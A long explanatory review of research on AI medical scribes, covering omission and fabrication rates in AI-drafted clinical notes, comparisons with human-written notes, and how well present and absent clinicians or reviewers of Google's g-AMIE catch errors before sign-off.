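Error rates per sentence look much lower. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors compared 450 AI-written notes with their transcripts, sentence by sentence. They found invented content in 1.47% of the notes' sentences and judged that the notes had wrongly left out 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences. The omissions came to 1,712 sentences, or nearly four per note. Most were minor, but 286 could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 84 of the invented sentences. The notes came from 18 experimental set-ups, some much worse than others, so these are not the rates of a finished product.

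### Eleven scribes against human note-takers

In a study published in April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration compared notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote from audio recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the human notes scored higher in all five cases, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

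The gap was widest for a patient with acute low back pain. The Hospitalist reported that the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 points and the AI notes 20.3. That recording had background noise, according to epocrates, so the difference partly reflects people's ability to follow speech in a noisy room.

The clinicians in this study had not been at the visits either, yet they wrote better notes than the software. This is some evidence that a clinician who listens to a whole recording can pick out what matters. But these clinicians wrote their notes from scratch, which forces a person to listen closely. A reviewer who skims a finished draft and plays back a few passages might do much worse. The study also could not show what sound alone leaves out, because the clinicians and the software had the same audio.

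Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, pointed out in The Hospitalist that the study scored unedited drafts, although clinicians often edit a draft before it enters the chart.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

If a note lists a drug that the patient does not take, the doctor who saw the patient may recognise the mistake on reading it, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to prompt doubt. Biro and colleagues write that finding an omission requires the clinician to recall details from the encounter, which gets harder after several more patients.

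A clinician who was not at the consultation and has only the draft has no memory to check it against. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, told The Hospitalist that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because "the surrounding note still reads coherently".

A doctor who was not at the consultation can still notice some omissions. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. Scribe A's note kept the advice but gave no diagnosis. Any doctor would expect a diagnosis there and could ask why it was missing. The same applies to a note that records a new prescription but no allergy status.

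AI drafts can also omit things that no reader would expect to find. In another consultation, the doctor told a patient who worked as a nurse to stay off work, and the note left this out. The plan would look complete to anyone who had not heard the conversation.

A reviewer can find such omissions with a transcript, but it is slow. The outside clinician who checked findings for Fox and colleagues took a median of two minutes per item, and less than 90 seconds when a quotation from the transcript was enough to decide. The slowest item, about a missing diagnosis, took 13.9 minutes. She had to go through the whole transcript to judge it, even though she had been told what was supposedly missing. This was one person and one item, but the task is harder for a reviewer who does not know what to look for. AI checkers help only partly, because they are also much worse at finding omissions than additions.

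### Five errors and who could catch them

On one telephone call in the Fox census, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. Scribe C's note still included a physical examination section that described the rash. The doctor would know there had been no examination, but a colleague who wasn't on the call would see what looked like an ordinary finding. The colleague could catch the error without a transcript if the appointment system listed the consultation as a telephone call.

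In this case, a reviewer can settle the question from the transcript because the doctor mentioned the problem. But at a face-to-face visit, the transcript can be the same whether the doctor examined the patient in silence or not at all. A reviewer would then have no way to tell whether the examination in the note had happened.

During a consultation in the US, the doctor suggested a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and immediately changed the plan: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's draft recorded the spica as applied. Fox and colleagues found this error in notes from two products, but only for this one consultation, so they do not give an error rate.

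A clinician who was at the consultation would probably remember which device the patient left with. Someone who wasn't there might notice a conflict with the plan, since some of the notes contradicted themselves. The transcript contains the correction, but a hurried reviewer could miss it. If they search for "thumb spica" and stop at the first result, they will find the doctor proposing one, which seems to confirm the note.

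Suppose a patient mentions breathlessness while talking about something else, and the AI scribe leaves it out. The doctor who was there can restore it only if they remember it. A reviewer who wasn't there and has only the draft can't tell it is missing, unless it appears elsewhere in the chart. A reviewer with the transcript can find it, but only by reading everything the patient said and deciding whether each part belongs in the note. Having a transcript may be more useful here than having been present, especially if the doctor reviews the draft hours later.

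One doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day. Scribe B recorded 500 mg up to four times daily, which is half the dose. People do take paracetamol that way, so the draft looks fine. Any clinician could see the error when Scribe C recorded a temperature of 13.7°C instead of 37°C. But the note also presented the temperature as a measurement from the consultation, and a reader of the draft could not have known that the patient had taken it at home.

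A transcript works well for checking doses because the reviewer only has to compare two numbers, but it fails if the speech recognition software misheard the number, as with the facemask instruction in the orthodontic test. Clinicians who were present catch some of these mistakes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) studied feedback from clinicians using scribes in outpatient care and found that 18.5% of the safety-related feedback concerned medication errors, including wrong doses. Feedback covers only the errors that users noticed and reported, so it can't be used to estimate how many wrong doses they signed.

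**An AI draft will omit an examination finding that nobody spoke aloud.** If a doctor presses on a patient's abdomen, feels that one side is tender and says nothing, neither the draft nor the transcript will mention it. A clinician who wasn't there would have no reason to suspect an omission, even with both documents. Of the five errors, this is the only one that requires the signer, or someone the signer can ask, to have been at the consultation.

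Doctors can avoid some of these omissions by describing the examination aloud. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, said in Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) that this feels "a little weird" at first. Once the doctor has said "tender on the right", a clinician who wasn't there can check the note against those words.

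Narration helps less with the hesitation and body language that scribes also miss, since few doctors would say aloud that a patient looked frightened.

The table shows who could catch each error, assuming everyone reads carefully. It is based on reasoning about what each reviewer can compare the draft with, not on measurement.

| Error in the draft | Present clinician | Absent clinician with the draft alone | Absent clinician with the transcript |
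|---|---|---|---|
| Physical examination invented for a telephone call | Yes | Only if the note or the appointment record shows that it was a call | Yes, if the conversation makes this clear |
| Splint proposed and retracted, but recorded as applied | Yes, if he or she remembers the change of plan | Only if the note contradicts itself | Yes, if he or she reads past the first mention |
| Symptom left out | Only if he or she remembers it | No, unless the chart mentions it | Yes, but only by reading the whole transcript |
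| Wrong dose | Yes, if he or she remembers the right one | Only if the dose is implausible or conflicts with the chart | Yes, unless the transcript is wrong too |
| Examination finding never spoken aloud | Yes, if he or she remembers it | No | No |

Catching an error is also easier than correcting it. A clinician who was absent from the chest pain consultation could see from the transcript that the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and that nothing supported the aspirin allergy in the draft, but still would not know what the patient had said. The doctor in the room might have heard the answer, while anyone else would have to ask that doctor or the patient.

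### What a camera adds

An AI scribe that records video could give absent clinicians some of the information that only a witness now has. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) tested one on medication histories, the interviews in which a pharmacist establishes what medicines a patient takes. Ten pharmacists used smart glasses to film simulated interviews with the medicine packets in view. A version of Google's Gemini model then filled in a form with each medicine's name, strength, dose and purpose.

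Across 100 test interviews, the scribe got 98% of 2,160 items right with video and 81% with sound alone. Nearly all of the improvement came from omissions, which fell from 358 to 10. With sound alone, the scribe recorded the strength and form of the medicine correctly only 28% of the time, presumably because people seldom read the whole label aloud. That field accounted for about two thirds of the audio-only errors. Video made no difference to how accurately the scribe recorded the reason for taking each medicine, which people do say aloud.

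The omissions in this study were easier to catch than a forgotten symptom because the scribe had a fixed form to fill in. Menz and colleagues counted an omission when the scribe marked an item as missing although the recording contained it, so a reviewer could see the gap. The team could resolve all ten remaining omissions from the scribe's transcript and its still images of the packets, and a pharmacist who wasn't there could probably have done the same.

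Video did less to prevent false statements. The scribe made 36 with video and 52 without, a difference that could be due to chance. In one of the 36, the scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies, and a reader of the form would have had no reason to question it.

The comparison also somewhat favoured video. The team had refined its prompts on video recordings and said that audio-only accuracy might improve with similar refinement. The labels were newly printed, and lighting and noise conditions were mostly good.

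Menz and colleagues did not test physical examinations. A camera might well capture a rash or a swollen leg, which would let an absent clinician check findings that the doctor never described. It could not record that a lump felt hard or that an abdomen was tender, except through the patient's reaction. Flinders University's *The next leap for AI scribes provides eyes in the clinic* (2026) lists privacy, consent and data security among the issues to address before such scribes are used in practice. These issues would be more serious for examinations than for medicine packets, because the camera might film an undressed patient.

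### What happens to an error after sign-off

Other people and programs start to rely on a note once a clinician signs it. In *AI Scribe Safety*, a letter with an argument but no new data, Sorin and Klang (2026) describe how an error can spread. If the note leaves out breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it. A wrong dose may pass into the next medication list. If the reason for a plan is missing, a later doctor may follow the plan without knowing why. Referral letters, billing codes and AI summaries can all draw on the same note.

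Copying and pasting spread errors in this way before AI scribes did. When absent signers have no source record, their main check is to compare the draft with the chart, and copying weakens that check. If a wrong dose is already on the medication list, the next draft that repeats it will match the chart and appear correct.

A false entry in a medical record can affect a patient's later care. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that a man in London was invited to a screening appointment for people with diabetes, which he did not have, because of a summary in his medical record. The summary was written by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that summarises records and is not an ambient scribe. It also listed suspected heart disease and a hospital address that did not exist. NHS officials called the incident a one-off human error.

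The man first took the letter for an administrative mistake. According to Patient Safety Learning, the error was discovered the next day, when a nurse questioned the diagnosis at his routine blood test. He told the nurse he was not diabetic, and they looked through his record together. The false entry dated from around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis.

Healthwatch England, which represents patients, warned in August 2026 that undetected scribe errors could stay in medical records permanently. One of its cases was a woman whose AI-generated summary wrongly listed "demyelination", a type of nerve damage that can be a sign of multiple sclerosis (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

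Patients are present at their own consultations, so they can correct some errors that an absent clinician has signed. The man in London knew that he didn't have diabetes. He would have found it much harder to spot a wrong examination finding, because patients often don't know what the doctor felt or heard.

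## How well do clinicians check notes of their own consultations?

Clinicians find errors in AI drafts of their own consultations, including serious ones, but the published studies do not show how many they miss. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians reported a problem in about a third of the drafts they assessed. They worked from memory, and nobody checked their answers against recordings. When researchers compared notes that doctors had written without AI with recordings of the consultations, they found that the notes often left things out or described things that had not happened.

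*From authoring to editing*, a framework for teaching trainee doctors to use ambient scribes, sets two conditions for relying on the physician's review. The physician must be competent at reviewing and must actually do the review. According to the framework, the published evidence doesn't show whether either condition is met, because most studies of scribes in use measure time and workload.

### What physicians found in their own drafts

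In July and August 2024, 31 UC Davis physicians, most of them in family or internal medicine, used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor and colleagues asked the physicians to assess some of the drafts from their own visits, and the physicians assessed 356. In a short survey covering four kinds of error, they rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

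The physicians reported omissions in 64 drafts (18%) and invented content in 41 (11.5%). In another 33 (9.3%), the scribe had included something that was really said but did not belong in the note or concerned someone else, such as an anxiety drug the patient's spouse was taking. Four drafts contained biased wording or omissions. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5, which meant a risk of serious harm. These errors included a false statement that the patient had diabetes, an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, and the omission of a CT scan the doctor had discussed.

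Some of these errors would have been hard for anyone else to spot. One draft wrongly stated that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a common diabetes drug. A colleague who had not been at the visit would have read that as a routine plan.

But the survey defined an omission as information that the physician checking the draft would have included if writing the note without AI. A symptom that the scribe left out and the physician had also forgotten therefore did not count as an omission. The 18% covers only drafts in which a physician noticed an omission, and the true share of drafts with omissions is probably higher. A physician might also have mistaken a remark they had forgotten for an invention by the scribe.

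The physicians in the pilot were probably more careful than usual, because they had volunteered and had a form listing the errors to look for. A doctor clearing a list of drafts at the end of a clinic has no such form. Despite repeated reminders, most of the volunteers assessed fewer than the 20 drafts they were asked for, and the median was 11. The software dates from 2024, so current products may make fewer errors or different ones.

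Self-assessment is common in this field. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a more recent study of one medical group, clinicians also audited their own notes. The paper states that independent validation is difficult because the developers' algorithms are proprietary. This is a weak reason to rely on self-audit alone, because auditors can compare notes with recordings without knowing how the software works, as Fox and colleagues did in their census of three scribes.

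### What the randomised trial measured

The trial by Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, was much larger. From November 2024 to January 2025, it randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties at UCLA Health to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Physicians in the scribe groups used the software in only about a third of their visits.

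In surveys, physicians in the trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. There was one mild adverse event. The most common inaccuracies were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review that discusses the trial, reports that the physicians did not strongly endorse the statement that the drafts were "at least as good as my own".

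Random assignment made the comparison of writing time fair. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla relative to the control group and did not change significantly with DAX. The trial's evidence on accuracy is no stronger than an ordinary survey's, because the ratings are physicians' general impressions of the drafts and can't reflect errors they never noticed. The ratings also don't show what was left in the notes after sign-off.

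John Mafi, the trial's senior author, concluded that the technology requires "active physician oversight, not passive acceptance". The inaccuracies justify that advice, but the trial did not test whether physicians follow it.

### What an unedited draft can show

Software can record how much of a draft the doctor changed, which seems a more objective measure of review. The vendor of the UC Davis scribe counted every word that physicians added, deleted or replaced, and divided the total by the length of the final note. Because of technical problems, these figures were available for only 960 notes. The median was 9%, and physicians left 143 of the notes (14.9%) unchanged.

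The 143 unedited notes were not necessarily signed without review, because a physician who reads a draft carefully and finds it correct will also leave it unchanged. Physicians gave about two thirds of the drafts in the assessed sample full marks, so the share of drafts that needed no correction may have been well above 15%.

An unedited note isn't necessarily wrong, either. If the 143 notes had errors at the same rate as the assessed drafts, about eight would have contained a potentially serious error. The real number was probably lower, because physicians are more likely to leave good drafts alone. The pilot doesn't show what it was, because Taylor and colleagues report edits for a different set of notes from the one the physicians assessed.

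The amount a doctor edits a note does not reliably show how thoroughly they checked it. Changing "left" to "right" in a 400-word note alters only 0.25% of the words but may prevent an operation on the wrong knee. A doctor who dislikes the scribe's style can rewrite half the note and still miss a wrong dose. At UC Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. They used the same product, so differences in the number of errors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Some of it must reflect taste, specialty and how much the doctor adds by hand. In ear, nose and throat medicine, for example, the median share was 34.4%, though this is based on only 21 notes.

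The measure is more useful for following one physician over time. If a physician who used to correct most drafts starts leaving nearly all of them unchanged, either the drafts have improved or the physician is reading them less closely. Comparing a few of the notes with recordings of the consultations would show which.

### Memory and delay

A clinician who was at the consultation checks the draft against memory, so the timing of the check matters. At UC Davis, the median assessment began 3.9 hours after the recording ended, and a quarter began more than 21 hours after. Taylor and colleagues point out that same-day review limits recall problems. But in a clinic with 15-minute appointments, a doctor could see about 15 more patients in 3.9 hours.

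For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area, five of whom they had also watched at work. One had noticed things to add and remove but could not find time between patients, and wondered, "Will I remember it until then?" Another described finding a statement in the note that he or she did not recognise, and guessed that the odds were "50/50" whether the patient had said it without the doctor hearing or the scribe had made it up. A doctor in that position can't say whether the draft is right, despite having been at the consultation, but could find out from a recording.

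Scribes may also weaken doctors' memory of the consultation, which they need to check the note. Five of the 17 doctors said they remembered less about their patients since they had started using a scribe. One used to look at last month's note and recall the whole visit within 15 seconds, but could not do this with the scribe's notes. This doctor suspected that writing the note had fixed the visit in memory. A few users in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, also complained that AI summaries did not bring back the consultation as their own notes did.

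Typing also helped the Toronto doctor notice, while the patient was still in the room, that some questions remained, because the note looked too short. With a scribe, the doctor may discover the gap only after the patient has left.

Other clinicians report the opposite effect on memory. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Pediatric Hematology—Oncology* (Talman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports on a clinic for children with cancer and blood diseases at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Some of the six regular users there said that the draft helped them recall the conversation when they finished a note later. Both experiences are believable. A draft is a considerable help to a doctor who would otherwise start from a blank page two days after the visit. But it can only prompt memories of what it contains, so it may do little to bring back a symptom the scribe left out. It might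 even make an invented detail feel familiar. None of these studies tested that, and all of them rely on what small numbers of clinicians said about their own memories.

Delays can be much longer than four hours. At the Vanderbilt clinic, the regular users closed fewer than one in ten of their scribe-drafted notes on the day of the visit, and just under half within a week. They closed their other notes sooner, but the difference was no longer significant once Talman and colleagues adjusted for the individual clinician, the length of the appointment and the time of day. Closing a note late does not always mean checking it late, since one clinician finished the text on the same day but kept the note open until complicated laboratory results came back.

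In other studies, scribes seem to help clinicians close appointments sooner. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* found that clinicians closed more appointments on the same day when they used an ambient scribe. *Impact of a medical scribe on clinical efficiency and quality* also reported faster closure with human scribes, and warned that a longer delay can lead to omissions and inaccuracies.

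That warning is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence of how quickly accuracy declines. Michael Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, plotted the quality of clinicians' notes against how often the clinicians finished them within 24 hours. They saw no clear pattern, but with only 11 clinicians they could easily have missed one. They also compared prompt clinicians with slow ones, rather than testing the same clinician after an hour and again after a day.

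### Notes that doctors wrote without AI

Doctors' notes contained many errors before AI scribes arrived. For *How accurate is the medical record?*, Saul Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) sent actors posing as patients, with hidden audio recorders, to 36 physicians in the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system. The team compared 105 of the physicians' notes with the recordings and found at least one error in nine notes out of ten. The notes had 636 errors in total, about six per note. They left out a finding 455 times and recorded something that had not happened 181 times.

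Some of the errors affected billing. The notes supported a higher charge than the recording did in 21 visits, and a lower one in four. Some of the 181 events may still have happened, because an audio recorder can't register a silent examination.

For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) used observers in the room, who could see the doctors examine patients. They followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 consultations at two US hospitals. The doctors believed the study was about how they spent their time. Observers ticked off each part of the body the doctor examined, and the researchers later listened to recordings to find out which symptoms came up.

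The observers confirmed only 53.2% of the body systems that the notes described as examined. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the body systems whose symptoms the notes listed as discussed. The second figure is low partly because doctors often used a stock phrase meaning that all other systems were normal, which the researchers counted as a claim to have asked about all 14. When they ignored the phrase, the figure was 54.2%. A supervising doctor had also signed each note. Human scribes helped with about half of the notes, and those were about as accurate as the rest.

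The doctors' notes were more accurate about the part of the body most relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers failed to confirm the recorded examination of that area in only three of 55 cases, but they failed to confirm 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. Three of the original 12 doctors withdrew when they learned the study's real purpose, and including their notes might have changed the result.

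Berdahl and colleagues suspected that the discrepancies came from text that the record system fills in automatically. A doctor is unlikely to falsely remember looking in a patient's ears, but can easily leave in a ready-made line saying they were normal. AI drafts create the same temptation, since they can also report normal findings from an examination that nobody carried out.

Michael Weiner and colleagues compared notes with transcripts of 49 video-recorded visits by real patients, in clinics that used no scribes. Only 15 notes fully covered the medical issues that patients had raised. Forty-five notes fully covered the personal and social issues that clinicians had raised, but only 22 fully covered those that patients had raised. Close to half of the notes contained information that the researchers expected to find in the transcript but could not. These problems occurred even though the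 clinicians knew they were being recorded. Some of the omissions may have been deliberate, because a clinician can reasonably decide that an issue is minor or already dealt with.

The highest error count comes from a recent audit by an AI model. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to their scribe census, used the model to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with the transcripts of their consultations. Researchers treat these notes as the correct answers when they test note-writing software. The model found at least one material discrepancy in every note, meaning one that could change how a reader understood or managed the patient's condition. The average was 10.7 per note in the UK collection and 7.1 in the US one. Missing facts were the most common problem. Some notes also recorded a doctor's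 tentative remark, such as "i think you've got a little contusion", as a definite diagnosis.

The 100% figure needs several qualifications, most of which Fox and colleagues acknowledge. A single AI model audited the notes against a strict standard. The UK notes were meant to be brief, so many of their omissions were deliberate. The consultations were simulated, and nobody's treatment depended on the notes. Fox and colleagues put more weight on the number and seriousness of the discrepancies than on the 100% figure.

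Comparing that 100% with the census's 31.3% also doesn't show that AI scribes are more accurate than doctors. The AI notes in the census got the benefit of the doubt and the human-written notes did not. Under a looser standard for counting errors, nearly all the sampled AI notes had an error too.

### What the doctor who was there still knows

Supporters of sign-off by the treating clinician can accept all of this evidence and reply that, in most of these failures, the clinician knew enough to catch the error. A doctor whose note describes an ear examination that never happened could have recognised the mistake by stopping to think. More time, a shorter note or an earlier review might have been enough, whereas a colleague who was not at the consultation could have had all three and still not known whether the examination took place.

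The Toronto interviews support this reply. Fourteen of the 17 doctors said that scribes left out things that nobody had put into words, such as where a patient points when saying that it hurts "here". In one case, the doctor and patient discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure. Both knew that the patient had metastatic cancer, but neither mentioned it, and the draft omitted it. A colleague who was not at the consultation could have found the cancer in the chart, but not the place where another patient had pointed.

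Some physicians who use AI scribes also report catching fabricated or misrepresented examination findings in drafts. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* includes such reports among 428 survey responses from 279 physicians. A reviewer with only the transcript might miss these errors.

A scribe may also help doctors notice more about their patients. Two doctors interviewed by Huang and colleagues said they noticed more body language now that they weren't typing. One mentioned fast breathing and how patients protect a sore part of the body. If the complaints about memory are also right, some doctors now observe more during the visit but remember less of it afterwards, which is a reason to check the draft before the next patient comes in.

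Doctors can say their findings aloud for the microphone, but there are some they would rather not say in front of the patient. One of the Toronto doctors felt a lump and told the patient that it needed further investigation. After the visit, she added to the note that the mass was large, did not move and was fixed to the chest, details that she "would never say" to the patient. If she had signed the draft without adding them, a colleague with the full recording would have learned about the lump, but not why it worried her.

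## How well do doctors check consultations they did not attend?

Doctors approve most AI drafts of consultations they did not attend, and the evidence suggests that they miss many errors. In a simulation that planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Those doctors could read the patient's message, so a lack of information does not explain most of the misses. Neither that study nor Google's three studies of its medical AI gave the same drafts to doctors who had attended the consultation and doctors who had not.

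### A doctor reviews an AI's interview

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of an absent reviewer. It studies asynchronous oversight, in which a doctor who took no part in a consultation reviews it afterwards. The system tested, g-AMIE, is a restricted version of AMIE, Google's research AI for conversations with patients. It takes a history by text chat but must not give the patient a diagnosis or recommend treatment, and a second AI component screens each reply for such advice. At the end of the chat, g-AMIE summarises the history and asks the patient to confirm it. It then drafts a clinical note and a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps.

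A doctor reviews the draft note and message on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which the team designed with ten outpatient doctors. The chat transcript is on the left, the note is in the middle and the message is on the right. The note has four parts: what the patient reported, measurable findings, the assessment and the plan. The doctor can edit everything except the transcript, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

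Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios in three chats, one with g-AMIE, one with an early-career primary care doctor, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 40 clinicians in the two control groups also had to withhold advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty other, more experienced primary care doctors, all of whom had supervised colleagues, then reviewed the drafts. The researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient.

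Nineteen other doctors rated the results. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) reports that the actors, reviewers and raters did not know whether a person or the AI had taken the history. Some may have guessed which, because the AI's notes were much longer.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
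| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the quality of the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, according to an AI grader | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Raters judged the overall result poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

### Whether the reviewers' edits helped

The reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit the plan in half of g-AMIE's notes, and they often added a test or advised more urgent care. Vedadi and colleagues also found that reviewers consistently corrected invented content, some of which was potentially serious. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so argued that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. The transcript showed the error, but a doctor who read only the note would have seen a reasoned argument against the diagnosis.

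Yet the edits made the diagnosis better in only four of the 60 g-AMIE scenarios and worse in 13 (21.7%). This is partly because the AI's diagnosis was usually right to begin with, which left little to improve. The team also suggests regression towards the mean, in which an unusually high score tends to be followed by a lower one. Edits to the human clinicians' drafts, which started from a lower level, generally improved the diagnosis. Reviewers improved g-AMIE's follow-up advice but tended to make its test recommendations worse.

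The raters considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios. In 43.3% they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in the other 6.7% they thought there was too little information. They judged 40% or fewer of the decisions based on the human clinicians' drafts to be appropriate.

Some of that 43.3% probably reflects disagreement more than carelessness. Unlike the reviewers, the raters had the scenario's correct answer. Reviewers also had no training in the task and no specific clinic setting to work from, so they could reasonably differ from the raters about which tests a patient could get or how much detail another doctor would need. Even so, a hospital could not take the 93.3% approval rate as evidence that nearly all the messages were fit to send.

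The reviewers did not know which drafts came from software, so the study also provides little evidence about automation bias. A doctor who knows an AI wrote the draft might trust it too much, or check it more closely than one written by a colleague.

### How much time the review took

Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than doctors in an earlier AMIE study spent on a full text consultation.

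The real saving could be smaller. The two times come from separate studies, and text consultations may make doctors look slow because they are more used to talking to patients than typing to them. The figure also leaves out any follow-up consultations the reviewers asked for. Seven of the reviewers told Vedadi and colleagues that editing was mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing staff at once.

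Doctors may spend longer editing an AI's reply to a patient than they would need to write one, researchers concluded. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes their analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors.

### Why text chat suits an absent reviewer

In a text chat, the transcript contains the whole exchange. It cannot contain speech recognition errors, such as a wrong dose, or omit gestures, such as a nod. Nobody examined the patient, so the draft could not leave out a tender abdomen that a doctor felt but never mentioned. Actors typed in findings such as a temperature. The reviewer could therefore read all the information g-AMIE had, which is rarely true of a colleague reviewing an ordinary consultation.

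The patient had also just confirmed a summary of the history. With an ambient scribe, the doctor who signs the note may be the first person to check it.

This makes g-AMIE close to a best case for review by doctors who were not present, at least in terms of information. Reviewers who struggle with a complete transcript are unlikely to do better with a partial one. Vedadi and colleagues argue that their results are a lower bound for such systems, since doctors would improve with training and familiarity. Both arguments can be right, because training would help reviewers use the record but would not add information to it.

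A complete transcript can still lack information a reviewer needs if nobody asked the patient for it. Each scenario had ten warning symptoms that the examiners considered important to cover, and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average. That was more than either control group covered, and a good clinician would not ask about all ten. But a reviewer who wanted one more answer, such as whether the pain had spread to the arm, could not ask the patient and could only send the message or request a new consultation.

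In the interviews, reviewers said they wanted to be able to call the patient, arrange tests or send someone for emergency care. They also said they would always want to verify certain warning symptoms and examination findings directly.

### Planted errors in messages to patients

Biro and colleagues, who also audited two commercial scribes, counted how many known errors doctors let through in a separate 2025 study of AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages. None of Google's studies counted this. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in one hospital system each reviewed 18 fictitious messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors corrected them before "sending".

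Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. Two were factual errors, a misspelt drug name and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two were dangerous omissions. One reply missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and another treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

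On average, the doctors missed the errors in 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, some must have edited a draft without correcting its error.

The study does not show that omissions are harder to catch than factual errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, so the counts for any two errors differed by at most two doctors. The child's ketoacidosis was among the most often missed, with only five doctors catching it. But two examples of each type are too few for a comparison, and omissions were easier to find than usual because the patient's message was on the screen, where a doctor could notice that the reply ignored an urgent symptom.

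The doctors were not suspicious enough of the drafts. Ninety per cent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have been less vigilant because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. If so, better software could make review worse, since a reviewer who comes across an error once a month has even less reason to look for one.

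The two-thirds figure does not apply directly to consultation notes, because the messages were not based on a consultation and no real patient could be harmed. The result is better evidence of how doctors read plausible AI text than of how missing a consultation affects their checking. A doctor who had attended the consultation might read the note just as quickly, although remembering what happened could make some errors stand out.

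### A doctor watches live

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), real patients used AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults typed to it up to five days before an urgent appointment. This version could suggest possible diagnoses to patients. A doctor watched every chat live through screen sharing, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk, was distressed or asked to end it. Afterwards, 98 of the patients saw a different clinician, who had received the transcript and a summary.

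The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up in three cases. In one, the doctor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and in another, the doctor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the doctor corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming.

An absent reviewer with the transcript could have caught the wrong date and added the emergency advice to a later message. But the supervisor's question about symptoms needed an answer from the patient, which the supervisor got immediately. A reviewer reading the chat that evening would have had to phone the patient. This case was not an emergency, but in one that was, the patient might have needed an ambulance by then.

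Three remarks in 100 chats are weak evidence of how many errors a live observer catches. The study did not plant errors or count the ones that supervisors missed. Live supervision also saves no doctor time during the chat, and supervisors noted that older patients often needed long sessions. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, present live supervision as one way to maximise safety and contrast it with Google's work on later review.

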